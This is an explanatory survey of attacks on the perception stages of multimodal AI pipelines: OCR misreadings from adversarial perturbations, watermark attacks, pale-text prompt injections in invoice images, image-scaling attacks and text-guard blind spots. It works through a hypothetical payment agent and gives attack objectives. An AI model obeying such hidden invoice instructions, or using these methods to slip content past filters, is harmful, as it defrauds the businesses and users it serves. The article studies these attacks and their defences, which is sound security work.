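# Attacks on the perception components of modular multimodal AI systems

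## How perception components feed a language model, and how they can be attacked

In many AI systems that work with pictures, documents, screens or speech, separate programs process the raw input first, and the language model receives only their output. These programs may shrink an image, convert the text in it into characters (optical character recognition, or OCR), describe a photograph in words, or transcribe a recording. Such a system is called a modular pipeline, and the parts that turn pixels or sound into something the model can use are its perception components.

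An attack on a perception component alters an image, page, screen or recording so that the component passes false or unintended content to the language model. The attacker does not need direct access to the language model. Later filters often inspect only the component's output, which may no longer contain evidence of tampering.

### One invoice, from photograph to payment

In a hypothetical example, a building firm lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. A timber merchant photographs a paper invoice for €1,840.00 and emails the picture, which is 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, to the firm's accounts address. No person looks at it before the agent pays. Five components handle it in turn.

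1. The resizer shrinks the picture to 1,000 by 750 pixels, the largest size that the next component accepts. One pixel now stands for sixteen. Small print blurs or vanishes.
2. The OCR component turns the pixels into lines of characters: the merchant's name, the items, the total, the payment terms and an IBAN (an international bank account number). Colour, contrast and type size do not survive, and neither does a stamp or a signature.
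3. The text guard, a classifier that looks for dangerous or manipulative text and can block it, receives those characters. It passes on the same text if its verdict is "safe". It never receives the photograph.
4. The language model receives the firm's standing instructions together with the invoice text, and writes a payment order with four fields: payee, account, amount, due date. Everything else on the invoice drops out here, including any sign that a digit was smudged.
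5. The payment tool executes the order. It has four fields and no invoice to compare them with.

Each of these losses is reasonable on its own, but the system reduces the input, transcribes the reduced copy, and then passes only an extract of that transcript to the tool that acts on it.

Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* documents a commercial system that works in much the same order as the invented firm's. The agent monitors a mailbox, sends each PDF invoice to a separate OCR service, identifies the vendor and uses AI to draft the purchase invoice. If it creates a record for an unknown vendor, that vendor stays blocked until somebody at the company unblocks it. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent never posts an invoice without explicit human approval. The invented pipeline omits the human check at the end so that an error can pass through every step.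 The FAQ also mentions safety tests with malicious invoice content but gives no results.

### Why builders put a separate reader in front of the model

Some language models accept only text, so the system must convert images to text first. If the model accepts images, builders weigh cost against accuracy.

Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues (2026), in *Text, Pixels, or Both?*, gave four commercial models the same documents as OCR text, as page images and as both, with the same prompt and the same grading throughout. With whole documents as input, text cost $1.48 per hundred questions and took 3.7 seconds per question, on average. Images cost $2.78 and took 7.0 seconds. They also gave better answers: 70% correct against 63% on a company's support articles, and 66% against 57% on a public set of longer reports and manuals. (In the support articles, 93.6% of the questions needed visual or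 mixed evidence, so that gap probably overstates what images add for a plain letter.)

On 19 to 25% of questions, exactly one of the two forms led to a correct answer, which gives builders a reason to send both. Sending both did best on the support articles, at 72%, and cost $3.51 per hundred questions across the two collections. However, a guard that reads only text would then cover only one of the two inputs.

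The case for a separate reader looks weaker for invoices. Berghaus, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing*, tested eight models on invoices and receipts, both directly from the image and after a tool called Docling had converted the image into formatted text. On scanned receipts, the best model extracted 87% of the fields correctly from the image, while the best result after conversion was 47%. On clean synthetic invoices, nearly every model, large or small, scored about 85% after conversion, which suggests that the converter limited their accuracy. One small open model, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, did better with converted text, scoring 85% on the clean invoices compared with 46% from the image. So a firm that wants to run a cheap model on its own machines may still have good reason to use a separate reader.

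A natively multimodal model processes an image without a separate component first converting it to text. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Janowczyk, Laurier and colleagues, 2024) reviews the usual designs. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a connecting part (a single linear layer in LLaVA, an adapter with cross-attention in Qwen-VL) converts them into a form the language model can process alongside the words of the prompt. This can preserve layout and colour, but it leaves no transcript for a text guard to inspect, and software may still resize the image before the model receives it.

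### Three failures that a text guard can miss

Suppose the timber merchant is dishonest. If he wrote a higher total on the invoice, anybody who opened the picture later would notice. He would prefer a picture that looks right to people but makes the agent pay a different amount. A misreading, a hidden instruction or a reading mismatch could each produce that result, in different ways.

In a misreading, the photograph shows €1,840.00 and the OCR component outputs €7,840.00. OCR components also make such errors without an attack. Berghaus and colleagues, for example, found zeros in IBANs coming out as the letters O or U. To cause a particular error, a merchant has to add an adversarial perturbation, a small, computed change to the pixels. The guard then receives a well-formed invoice with a well-formed total and no manipulative sentence to detect. Check digits expose most errors in an IBAN,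 but a total has none, so another program would have to add up the item lines or look up the purchase order to catch the false 7.

A hidden instruction does not rely on an OCR error. Suppose a merchant adds a line of very pale grey type to the white margin of an invoice image, instructing whoever processes the invoice to pay into a different account. A person would not notice the line, but the OCR component transcribes it correctly and places it among the payment terms, where it looks like the rest of the text.

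This is a prompt injection, meaning text in untrusted content that a language model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022 and attributes the problem to how developers build prompts. They combine their own instructions and somebody else's content in one text, then treat the answer as though the two had been kept strictly separate. His example is a CV with hidden text that tells a recruiter's system to approve the candidate. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the software-security foundation OWASP's list of leading risks, also counts text that people cannot see as prompt injection, so long as the model parses it.

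Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data. David C argues that a language model has no such separation, because it only ever predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, add that the markers labelling one passage "system" and another "user" are themselves tokens, which an attacker can imitate. They also state a theorem that if a system decides what counts as a command from the content alone, some attacker-written content will pass for a command with non-zero probability. The theorem rules out a guarantee against injection, but the attack could still work half the time or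 once in a million attempts, and a guard that stops most injections is still worth having.

The guard in the invoice pipeline may well catch a crude injection. But David C warns against relying on filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording the injection. Rewording is easy in an invoice, where a notice of changed bank details is normal content. The best sign that something was wrong with this notice was that it was nearly invisible, but the OCR component discarded that information just before the text reached the guard.

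The damage an injection can do depends on what the model can access. Bhattarai and Vu single out systems that combine untrusted input, access to privileged data and the ability to act on the outside world. The invoice agent has all three. David C advises designers of tool-calling models to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. In the invoice agent's case, the attacker would have access to the firm's bank account.

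A reading mismatch is a difference between what two readers take from the same input. Suppose the builder sends the model both the OCR text and the reduced photograph to improve accuracy. The merchant then makes his line even fainter, so that the OCR component misses it. The guard correctly passes the transcript, which no longer contains the line, but the language model still reads the line in the photograph.

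Bhattarai and Vu illustrate the same technique with a chatbot whose operator filters typed text to block dangerous requests. A user writes a request for instructions for synthesising a dangerous compound into an image, uploads it, and types only a harmless request for help with the assignment in the photo. The filter checks only the typed message, so the model reads the dangerous request in the image and answers it. The example is an illustration rather than an experiment. The user is the attacker here and the victim in the invoice case, but both attacks exploit the same gap between a filtered channel and an unfiltered one.

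Chu (2026) gives the general argument for this in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. It is about the layers of an agent, but it also applies to text and pixels. If a defence checks only one representation and the attack's payload is entirely in another, the defence receives the same input with or without the attack. Its chance of raising an alarm therefore cannot change, however good the defence is. This is close to true by definition. The argument applies to the reading mismatch, where no improvement to the text guard would help until the guard also inspected the image that the model receives. It does not apply to the misreading or the hidden instruction, where the text does change and the guard passes it because it still looks like an invoice. A better guard might stop the hidden instruction, but to catch the misreading it would need something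 to compare the total with.

### What the attacker controls, wants and knows

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Chu describes attackers of AI agents by their position, knowledge, goal and persistence. For attacks on perception components, the attacker's position, goal and knowledge matter most.

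The merchant controls only one picture. He cannot change the resizer, the guard, the firm's instructions to the model or the payment tool. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) set a similar limit for attacks on web shopping agents in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*: a seller may alter the image or description of his own product, but not the user's request, other sellers' listings or the agent. An attacker who emails an image file can set every pixel exactly, but one who posts a sheet of paper has less control because somebody else's camera, angle and lighting affect the image.

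An attacker may want the perception component to make any error, or to produce one chosen output. An arbitrary error is easier to cause, and might be enough for a saboteur who wants payments to fail. A thief needs a chosen output, such as a particular sum or account number, and every character must match what he intended.

How an attacker can search for a perturbation depends on what they know about the target. In a white-box attack, they have the parameters of the component they are attacking. In a black-box attack, they can only submit inputs and observe outputs. In a transfer attack, they compute the perturbation on other models that they can inspect and hope that it also works on the target. Modular pipelines make white-box attacks more realistic. Wu and colleagues note that perception components often run on the user's side rather than on the model provider's servers, and are therefore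 likely to be models with published weights. An attacker can then have full knowledge of the perception component even when the language model behind it is closed. An attack designed around a defence that the attacker knows about is called an adaptive attack.

A hidden instruction requires much less. The merchant needs no access to parameters and no computation, only a reasonable guess about what text the OCR component will read and which instructions the model will follow.

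### The objective behind a computed perturbation

For a chosen output, Wu and colleagues write the attacker's problem in a form that fits many perception components:

maximise log p(target | x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The original image, x, is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The reduced invoice has 750,000 pixels, so its list has 2.25 million numbers. The perturbation δ is a list of the same length, and x + δ is the altered image. The target is the output the attacker wants, and p(target | x + δ) is the probability the component assigns to that output given the altered image.

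The logarithm does not change which δ is best, but it turns a product into a sum, which is easier to work with. The product arises because a component that writes one character after another assigns a string the product of its characters' probabilities. The string "€7,840.00" has nine characters, so if each has a probability of 0.9, the whole string has a probability of only about 0.39. This is one reason why a chosen output is harder to obtain than just any error. Text recognisers often need a different loss in place of this term. An attacker who would accept any error can instead lower the probability of the correct reading.

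The constraint limits how much each number in the list can change. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single number, up or down, and ε is the limit on it. Wu and colleagues use ε = 16/256, which they describe as a common standard for imperceptible changes. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, each colour value may move by at most 16 levels, about 6% of the range, so a mid-grey of 128 can end up anywhere between 112 and 144. An attacker may change all 2.25 million numbers, as long as each stays within the limit. A change within the limit can still be noticeable. Such a pattern is hard to see in a busy product photo, but it might show as a faint grain on the blank white of an invoice.

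An attacker with white-box access uses gradients to compute, for every number in the image, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the probability of the target output. The attacker then moves every number a little in the helpful direction, cuts back any change that exceeds ε, and repeats. This standard optimisation method is called projected gradient descent. An attacker without the parameters cannot compute the target model's gradients, so Wu and colleagues also tested a transfer version. They computed the change on four public versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, and then tried the altered image on closed commercial models.

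The formula describes a single component and leaves out the steps before and after it. In the invoice pipeline, the resizer comes before the OCR component. Resizing may remove the effect of a perturbation that the merchant computed for the OCR component alone, so he has to include resizing in his calculation. If the OCR component assigns a high probability to "€7,840.00", the false total enters the transcript, but whether the payment is made then depends on the guard, the language model and the payment tool.

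## Document pipelines: attacks on text recognition

Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, produced real misreadings similar to the one in the invoice example, a 7 in place of a 1. They altered images of printed text so that an OCR system output words they chose, while a person would still read the original words. They attacked Tesseract, a widely used open-source system whose trained parameters anyone can download. They assumed a white-box attacker who knows every stage of the system and the model of any program that later processes the text.

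### How Tesseract turns a page into text

Tesseract starts with page layout analysis, in which it finds the regions of the page that contain text and cuts them into images of one line each. It scales every line image to suit its recognition model, a neural network that outputs a sequence of characters, and then joins the lines into a transcript. (A PDF that already stores its text as characters can skip all this, and an attacker may hide text in that layer instead. Some phone agents, on the other hand, rely on a text recogniser for their screenshots.)

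Older recognisers, including earlier versions of Tesseract, cut each line into single letters and classified them separately. The version that Song and Shmatikov attacked processes the whole line with a network that carries information along it, so the output for a letter depends on the letters around it. This rules out the simplest attack, preparing altered images of single letters and pasting them in where needed. The attacker has to compute a new perturbation for each line, because one that turns "include" into "exclude" may fail to turn "internally" into "externally", even though the same two letters change.

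### The CTC loss and the attacker's objective

The network outputs one list of probabilities for every three pixels of the line's width. Each list covers 110 characters and a "blank", which stands for no character. A line usually yields far more lists than it has characters, and which lists belong to which character is not known in advance. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a common method for training such networks, handles this by taking into account every way the lists could spell the text.

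Take the word "cat" and a network that outputs six lists. Picking one symbol from each list gives a sequence of six symbols, such as c, a, a, blank, t, t. Merge neighbouring repeats, then remove the blanks, and "cat" remains. This makes the sequence a valid alignment of "cat". Another is c, c, a, blank, blank, t, and there are 84 in all. (A blank between two equal letters keeps them apart, which is how "letter" keeps both its t's.)

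The probability of one alignment is the product of the probabilities of its six symbols. The probability of "cat" is the sum over all 84 alignments:

p(t | x) = Σₐ Πᵢ p(aᵢ | x)

Here x is the line image, t is the text, a runs over the valid alignments and i over the positions. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, L_CTC = −log p(t | x), so it is small when the network considers the text likely. In training, developers adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss for the correct text. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to lower the loss for a false text:

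minimise c · L_CTC(f(x′), t′) + ‖x − x′‖² over x′

In this formula, x′ is the altered image, f(x′) is the network's output for it, and t′ is the text the attacker wants. The second term adds up the squared changes to all the pixels. The constant c sets how much change the attacker will accept to make the target text more probable. Wu and colleagues' formula capped the change to any single pixel value, whereas this one penalizes the total change, so it can allow strong changes if they affect only a few pixels.

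For the merchant's invoice, t′ would be the whole line with one digit changed. If a perturbation turned the 1 into a 7 but garbled the word beside it, the loss would still be high. But the attacker does not have to decide which slice of the image should yield which character, because any valid alignment will do.

### Antonyms, dates and numbers

A random misreading tends to produce gibberish, which a reader of the transcript would notice. Song and Shmatikov therefore looked for pairs of words with opposite meanings but similar spellings, such as "ascend" and "descend" or "overtly" and "covertly", since similar spelling keeps the perturbation small. They took 120 pairs of antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, with a limit of two to four letter edits depending on the length of the word. Both words in a pair had to be the same part of speech so that the false sentence would stay grammatical.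 The sentence may still be nonsense, as when "They carelessly fired the barn" becomes "They carelessly hired the barn". Song and Shmatikov suggest that an attacker could use a language model to filter out such cases.

They rendered these words in 16 font styles. In 13 of them, Tesseract output the antonym for more than 90% of the words. The rate was lowest for regular Courier, at 79%.

For whole documents, they used Hillary Clinton's published emails. In one email, the date in a dinner invitation was transcribed as Thursday, May 21 instead of Tuesday, May 19, a request for 5 minutes of her time became 50, and the sender's name changed from Terry to Jerry. In another, they changed "increase" to "decrease" in two places, so the transcript described the United States reducing its forces in Afghanistan while its allies sent more. Words from their short list of antonyms occur in 2,207 of the 7,945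 emails, so an attacker would often find something to change. The two emails are worked examples, and the paper gives no success rate for whole documents of this kind.

### Choosing words to mislead a classifier

If the transcript goes straight to another program, the attacker can choose the false words for their effect on that program. Song and Shmatikov did this against a classifier with a greedy search. For each word in a text, they listed the dictionary words within a small number of letter edits and found the one that most lowered the classifier's score for the correct answer. They then made these replacements one at a time, starting with the strongest, until the classifier failed. The altered text was the target t′ for the image attack.

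They tried this on two classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. With short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, they had to replace about 30% of the words on average to make the classifier assign the wrong label with high confidence. With longer reviews from IMDB, replacing 1 to 2% was enough. They then made images for 250 texts from each collection. Tesseract's output matched the target text in 92% of cases for Rotten Tomatoes and 88.7% for IMDB. The classifiers' accuracy fell from 100% to 5% on Rotten Tomatoes and to 0% on IMDB. Accuracy on IMDB could fall further than the match rate suggests because an imperfect copy of the target text often misled the classifier too.

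A third classifier sorted newsgroup posts into four topics: atheism, religion, graphics and space. The attacker chose in advance which wrong topic the classifier should assign. Tesseract output the intended text with 84.8% accuracy, and the classifier put 86.3% of the resulting texts under the chosen topic.

The starting point is 100% because Song and Shmatikov chose only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly and for which the greedy search had already fooled it in plain text. The figures for these 250 texts therefore measure how well the false text survives being delivered through an image, and overstate the chance of success with a randomly chosen review. Still, delivery through an image was the uncertain part of the attack, and most of the texts survived it.

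### Does it help the attacker that nobody reads the transcript?

Song and Shmatikov argue that pipelines are an especially good target because no person is meant to read or check the OCR output. That output therefore doesn't have to be grammatical or make sense, as long as it makes the next program do what the attacker wants.

The film review results partly support this. One transcript praised "one too the worst best actors", and the classifier's positive score for that review dropped from 0.91 to 0.07. A human reader would have noticed that phrase. But the image attack did not get easier. Tesseract produced the attacker's intended text in 85 to 92% of the pipeline cases, about the same as for single antonyms. The attacker also needed more knowledge, since the greedy search requires the classifier's scores. In the IMDB reviews, the changes were so few that a hurried reader might have missed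 them anyway.

The classifiers' outputs were also easy to change, because two of the three considered only which words occurred, not their order. A modern language model might recognise "one too the worst best actors" as a scanning error and discount it, but these experiments don't show whether it would.

Freedom from grammar does not help the merchant. He needs one exact, plausible figure, and Song and Shmatikov point out that language processing is unlikely to detect altered numbers and dates. He benefits because nobody compares the transcript with the picture. A person who approves the payment after reading only the extracted fields would not catch the false 7, but a program that adds up the item lines might. The claim therefore holds well for programs that classify whole texts, but for payments, whether anything checks the transcript matters more than whether a person reads it.

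### Limits in 2018: other recognisers and paper

The altered images worked only on the system for which Song and Shmatikov had computed them. They did not transfer to the older version of Tesseract, which reads letter by letter. They also failed on OCRopus, whose network is similar to the target system's, because it first turns every pixel pure black or pure white, which removes almost all of the perturbation. An attacker targeting OCRopus directly would include that step in the calculation, but the paper does not report an attempt.

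Printed documents were harder to attack. A perturbation has to be strong to survive printing and scanning, but Tesseract rejects images it rates as too noisy and outputs nothing. The researchers succeeded with one word. They printed an altered image of "Superiority" on A4 paper and scanned it, and Tesseract output "inferiority". The altered image was visibly noisy and differed from the clean one about five times as much as their digital examples did.

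### Hiding the perturbation in a watermark

Even a modest perturbation looks like dirt around the letters on a white page. Readers of office documents are used to ignoring watermarks, so *FAWA* (Chen, Sun and Xu, 2020) places a grey watermark over the word it attacks and changes only the pixels inside the watermark. The attack used white-box access and the CTC loss against Calamari-OCR, another open-source recogniser.

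All the targeted watermark attacks succeeded, whether they changed a letter or a whole word, and they needed about 60% less perturbation than the same attacks on a white background. Grey helps the attacker because it reduces the contrast between the letters and their background. The watermark can also be coloured, since the recogniser converts the page to grey first. In one demonstration, coloured watermarks changed the recognised text of a review from describing a film as one of the funniest ever to describing it as one of the scariest.

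Plain watermarks, with no computed change, cut the recogniser's accuracy from 100% to between 53% and 77% in four fonts, and to 7% in Courier, whose thin strokes are easily lost, so an attacker who would accept any error hardly needs an algorithm. Attacks aimed at a particular error depended heavily on the watermark's position. When Chen and colleagues moved it about ten pixels to the side, so that it no longer covered the letter they wanted to change, success fell below 50% in every font but Courier. When they instead computed watermarks that favoured the correct text, accuracy returned to 100%.

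The test images were clean, computer-generated text, and all of this took full access to the recogniser. A commercial OCR service returns only text.

### A newer recogniser, attacked from outside

Sun, Li and colleagues studied this harder case in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (August 2026). They attacked DeepSeek-OCR, a vision-language model that transcribes a whole page into formatted text, using one network for both layout analysis and recognition. Its parameters are public, but they treated it as a black box that returned only a string, without probabilities.

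Since they could not compute a CTC loss, they compared strings. If M is the total length of the passages that two strings a and b have in common, in order, their similarity is

ρ(a, b) = 2M / (|a| + |b|)

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the strings. Identical strings score 1. "€1,840.00" and "€7,840.00" share eight of their nine characters, so they score 16/18, or 0.89. To degrade the output, the attacker lowers its similarity to the original transcript. To rewrite it, he raises its similarity to the text he wants.

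To decide how to change the pixels, the method tests the image with a random pattern added and with the same pattern subtracted, then compares the two outputs. If one scores better, the method changes the image in that direction. The number of queries per step does not depend on the image's size, and a full attack takes at most 181 queries per page.

The attack did not reach its goal. Sun and colleagues counted it as successful on a page if the similarity between the new transcript and the original fell to 0.05 or less, and none of the nine English pages they completed met that threshold. Attempts at controlled rewriting on Chinese pages did not change the output at all. On a demonstration page outside the formal test, the model repeated itself until the transcript had grown from 7,775 to 27,411 characters, but the similarity was 0.057, still above the threshold.

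The difficulty comes partly from how similarity is scored. On a page of 2,000 characters, a transcript that differs from the target by one digit already has a similarity of 0.9995. Nearly all pixel changes leave that score unchanged, so comparing two outputs doesn't show how to adjust the image. The image also goes through JPEG compression before each query, which may erase small changes.

The pilot study by Sun and colleagues, which they describe as incomplete, is weak evidence that DeepSeek-OCR is robust. They had not yet compared their attacks with plain noise and blur or measured how much the output varies between runs on the same image, and they did not try a white-box attack. The pilot suggests, however, that an attacker who sees only text is much worse off than one who has the parameters.

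### Errors in where the text is

A transcript of an invoice is of little use without the positions of its text, because "1,840.00" could be a total, a tax base or an order number depending on where it appears. Many document systems therefore pass on each piece of text with a bounding box, the rectangle it occupies on the page.

In *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen Tien and Le (2025) measured how much the model after OCR depends on the recognized text and its bounding boxes. They changed the OCR output directly, rather than attacking an OCR component, by replacing characters and shifting boxes. In some tests they also moved or blurred the matching pixels. Shifted boxes had to overlap the original ones by at least 60% (the shared area divided by the combined area). Their main target, to which they had white-box access,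 was LayoutLMv3, a model that extracts fields using text, boxes and the page image. The table gives the loss in F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of extracted fields that are correct with the share of true fields that the model finds.

| Change to the OCR output | Forms (FUNSD) | Receipts (CORD) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of characters replaced at random | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| Unicode accent marks added to characters | 16.8 | 22.4 |
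| Boxes shifted at random | 7.9 | 1.3 |
| Boxes shifted by a computed amount | 13.3 | 4.8 |
| Computed box shifts, moved pixels and replaced characters together | 29.2 | 18.4 |

On forms, moving the boxes did at least as much harm as changing one character in ten, even though every word stayed correct. Forms depend heavily on which label is next to which field. In document question answering, however, random character changes lowered the answer score by 34.5 points, while random box shifts lowered it by 0.1.

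The damage also varied considerably between models. When all three changes were computed on LayoutLMv3 and applied to other models, its predecessor LayoutLMv2 lost 55.5 points on forms, while ERNIE-Layout, a competitor, lost 6.7. Random changes alone had already lowered LayoutLMv2's score by 40.8 points. These figures show how fragile the later stages are, but the merchant could not make these changes directly, because he controls a picture and cannot edit the boxes that the OCR component produces.

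However, a picture can cause such errors. Han, Dang and colleagues returned to the watermark idea in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (October 2026). They repeated the word "confidential" diagonally across the page, in strokes that covered about 8% of it, and computed changes only inside those strokes. One of their targets was MinerU2.5, a document parser that first analyses the layout, then decides which kind of recognition to use for each region, and finally extracts the content. The attack was white-box and targeted only the layout stage.

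Han and colleagues measured the edit distance between the extracted text and the true text on a benchmark of 1,651 pages, using a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The distance was 0.06 with an ordinary watermark and 0.84 with the computed one. To find out which stage caused the errors, they took 200 of the pages and combined the layout from one version of each page with the content from the other. The distance was 0.07 with the clean page's layout and the attacked page's content, and 0.84 with the reverse. The parser could still extract the attacked text almost perfectly, but the layout stage had sent the parser to the wrong places, and on 37 of the 200 pages the layout stage had found no content.

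A text guard classifies an empty transcript as harmless, and likewise a page with half its paragraphs missing. If the missing text is a contract clause or an invoice deduction, the language model processes the document without it and receives no indication that anything is missing.

### Reading documents without OCR

A natively multimodal model is still vulnerable even though it has no separate OCR stage and therefore no transcript to corrupt. It still has to turn pixels into words, and an attacker who has the model's parameters can compute a perturbation against that whole process.

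*Counterfeit Answers* (Pintore, Pintor and colleagues, December 2025) showed this with two small models, Pix2Struct and Donut, which take a page image and a question and output an answer. The attacker has white-box access and knows the question. Knowing the question is plausible because an automated system may well ask the same one about every invoice. The attacker minimises the model's loss for a false answer while capping the change to each pixel value, much as in Wu and colleagues' formula. The tests used 1,000 invoices with five questions each.

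When the attacker could change the whole page, Pix2Struct gave the false answer almost every time and Donut just under 80% of the time, even though the limit on the changes was four times as high for Donut. When changes were confined to a small square in the bottom right corner, where a stamp or logo might sit, the attack still worked nearly every time on Pix2Struct but less than 20% of the time on Donut. Forcing several false answers at once was harder, and on Donut the success rate was close to zero with only two.

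The false answers were only stock phrases, such as "Unclear" and "Try later". Pintore and colleagues expect the method to extend to sums of money, but they did not test that. Both models are weak by current standards. Before any attack, their answers on these invoices scored 51% and 41% on a measure of similarity to the correct answers, which is too low for a firm to rely on them to pay bills. The study tested no defences.

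Han and colleagues used their watermark to attack two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) and InternVL2.5 (8 billion). The attacker needs the vision encoder's parameters but not the questions or answers. The attack adjusts the watermark to make the encoder's output for the altered page as different as possible from its output for the clean page. It gives extra weight to the regions that have changed least, because one legible corner might be enough to answer a question.

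They put 5,349 questions about 1,285 pages to each model and counted how many of the answers that had been correct on the clean page were now wrong, beside the point or missing, as labelled by an automated judge:

| Input | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary watermark | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| Watermark with random noise | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| Watermark with computed changes | 96.8% | 71.9% |

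Fifteen volunteers judged all the original text on the same pages readable in about 98% of cases, with or without the computed changes. When Han and colleagues kept the watermark almost entirely to the empty parts of the page, 99% of Qwen2.5-VL's answers still failed. InternVL2.5 cuts the page into tiles before processing it, and only 22% of its answers failed with the watermark in the background. In Chen and colleagues' attack on a conventional recogniser, a shift of ten pixels cut the success rate by at least half, so at least one model without OCR gives the attacker more choice of where to place the watermark.

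But this attacker cannot choose what the model answers. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL replied "100,000,000 pounds" where the page gave 26,761, but the attacker had not chosen that number. The method is therefore more useful for sabotage than for theft. It is also slow, taking about 17 minutes of computation per page for Qwen2.5-VL, and it rarely transfers to a model with a different design. Watermarks computed for Qwen2.5-VL spoiled 12% of InternVL2.5's answers, compared with 9% for an ordinary watermark. Transfer within a family of models was sometimes much better. Images computed for InternVL2.5 spoiled half the answers of a smaller model in the same family.

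None of these studies attacks both designs on the same pages under the same limits, so they do not show which is safer. To plant a false total in an OCR pipeline, the merchant must know the recogniser, which is often open. If the model reads the page without OCR, he must know both that model and the question it will receive, and no study here has made one of the larger of these models give an answer the attacker chose.

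The firm can also check the output of the two designs in different ways. Nguyen Tien and Le note that OCR remains the usual choice in fields such as finance because every extracted value comes with a box that an auditor can trace to a place on the page. If the extracted total were a false €7,840.00, a clerk could follow its box back to the picture and find €1,840.00. A model without OCR may return only the figure, but the firm could also ask it for the item lines. Pintore and colleagues found that an attack on one answer mostly left the other answers about the page correct, so the lines would probably add up to the true total and expose the false one.

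## Image resizing before the model: the Gemini demonstrations

The invoice pipeline shrinks the merchant's photograph before any component reads it. The resizer has no learned parameters, so an attacker has no network to compute gradients on. But its arithmetic is fixed and usually public, so an attacker can calculate the result in advance and prepare an image that shows one thing at full size and another after resizing. In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits, in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, used such images to pass hidden instructions to several Google products.

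### Four pixels out of sixty-four

When a resizer reduces an image of 8 by 8 pixels to 2 by 2, each output pixel represents a block of 4 by 4. The simplest method, nearest neighbour, copies one pixel from each block, so four of the 64 pixels, about 6%, determine the whole result. If the image is white and an attacker turns only those four pixels black, the large image is white with four black dots, but the small image is solid black.

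Area averaging sets each output pixel to the mean of all sixteen pixels in its block. The same altered image comes out at (15 × 255 + 0) / 16 = 239, an almost white grey. To get black, the attacker would have to turn all 64 pixels black, and anybody looking at the large image would see that.

Bilinear resizing takes a weighted average of the nearest 2 by 2 pixels, so it uses 16 of the 64. Bicubic resizing uses the nearest 4 by 4 and fits smooth curves through them. That covers all 64 pixels here, but the middle four of each block count for far more than the twelve around them. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, give a general bound on the share of pixels that a resizer uses, which for equal scaling in both directions is

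r ≤ (σ / β)²

Here β is the factor by which the resizer shortens each side, and σ is the width of the window of pixels it combines. In the example β is 4, so window widths of 1, 2 and 4 give shares of 1/16, 1/4 and 1. The invoice pipeline also shortens each side by a factor of four. With nearest neighbour, 750,000 of the photograph's 12 million pixels would determine what the OCR component receives. If the merchant sent a picture twice as wide and twice as high, the share would fall to 1/64, and his changes would be harder to see.

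Aliasing causes this effect. A resizer that picks pixels at regular intervals is sampling the image, and by the Nyquist–Shannon theorem it must sample a repeating pattern at least twice per repetition to capture it. A resizer that samples every fourth pixel therefore cannot represent a pattern that repeats more often than every eight pixels. The finer pattern comes out as a different, coarser one instead of disappearing. The black dots in the example recur every four pixels, exactly where the resizer samples, so they come out as solid black. Quiring and colleagues describe the attack as targeted aliasing. Averaging protects against it by smoothing out fine patterns before they can alias.

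### Turning a sheep into a wolf

In the usual form of the attack, the attacker chooses both the picture that people will see and the picture that the model will receive:

minimise ‖Δ‖² over Δ, subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

S is the source image, Δ the change to it, T the small target image, and ε the largest deviation from T that the attacker accepts in any pixel. This objective contains no recogniser, unlike those for attacking text recognisers. In common image libraries, resizing amounts to multiplying the image by fixed matrices, so a standard solver can compute the change. The attacker needs to know only the resizing method and the output size.

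The merchant's target T could be a downscaled copy of his own invoice with the 1 changed to a 7. The OCR component would then correctly transcribe a false total, so a more robust OCR component would not help.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced the attack in *Seeing is Not Believing* with a picture of a sheep that became a wolf when resized. They also tested image-recognition services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent without knowing how the services resized images. Only a few methods and sizes are in common use, so 150 test images were enough to cover the likely combinations. They then hid a sheep in each of 935 pictures of other things. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled all of them as a sheep or goat, and Microsoft's service tagged more than 60% as "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and began to fix it, while Microsoft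 acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions.

Xiao and colleagues also noted that a white source image and a black target image are the hardest pair. As with other perturbations, the changes are visible on an invoice's white paper, but the merchant needs to alter only the strokes of one digit.

### Defences that held, with conditions

One of the two defences Quiring and colleagues proposed is to choose a resizer that takes every pixel into account. Area averaging does this, as do the bilinear and bicubic methods in Pillow, a widely used image library, which widen the window of pixels used for each output pixel as the reduction grows. OpenCV and TensorFlow, at least in the versions tested, kept that window fixed for the same methods. The 36 volunteers who viewed attack images missed the hidden picture in most of those made for OpenCV and TensorFlow once the reduction exceeded a factor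 of five, but always spotted it in images made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods.

The other defence keeps the vulnerable resizer but cleans the image first. A filter identifies the pixels the resizer will use and replaces each with the median of its neighbours, excluding neighbours the resizer will also use. The filter stopped every existing attack in the test, and an image classifier again recognised the original content in at least 99.6% of the attacked images.

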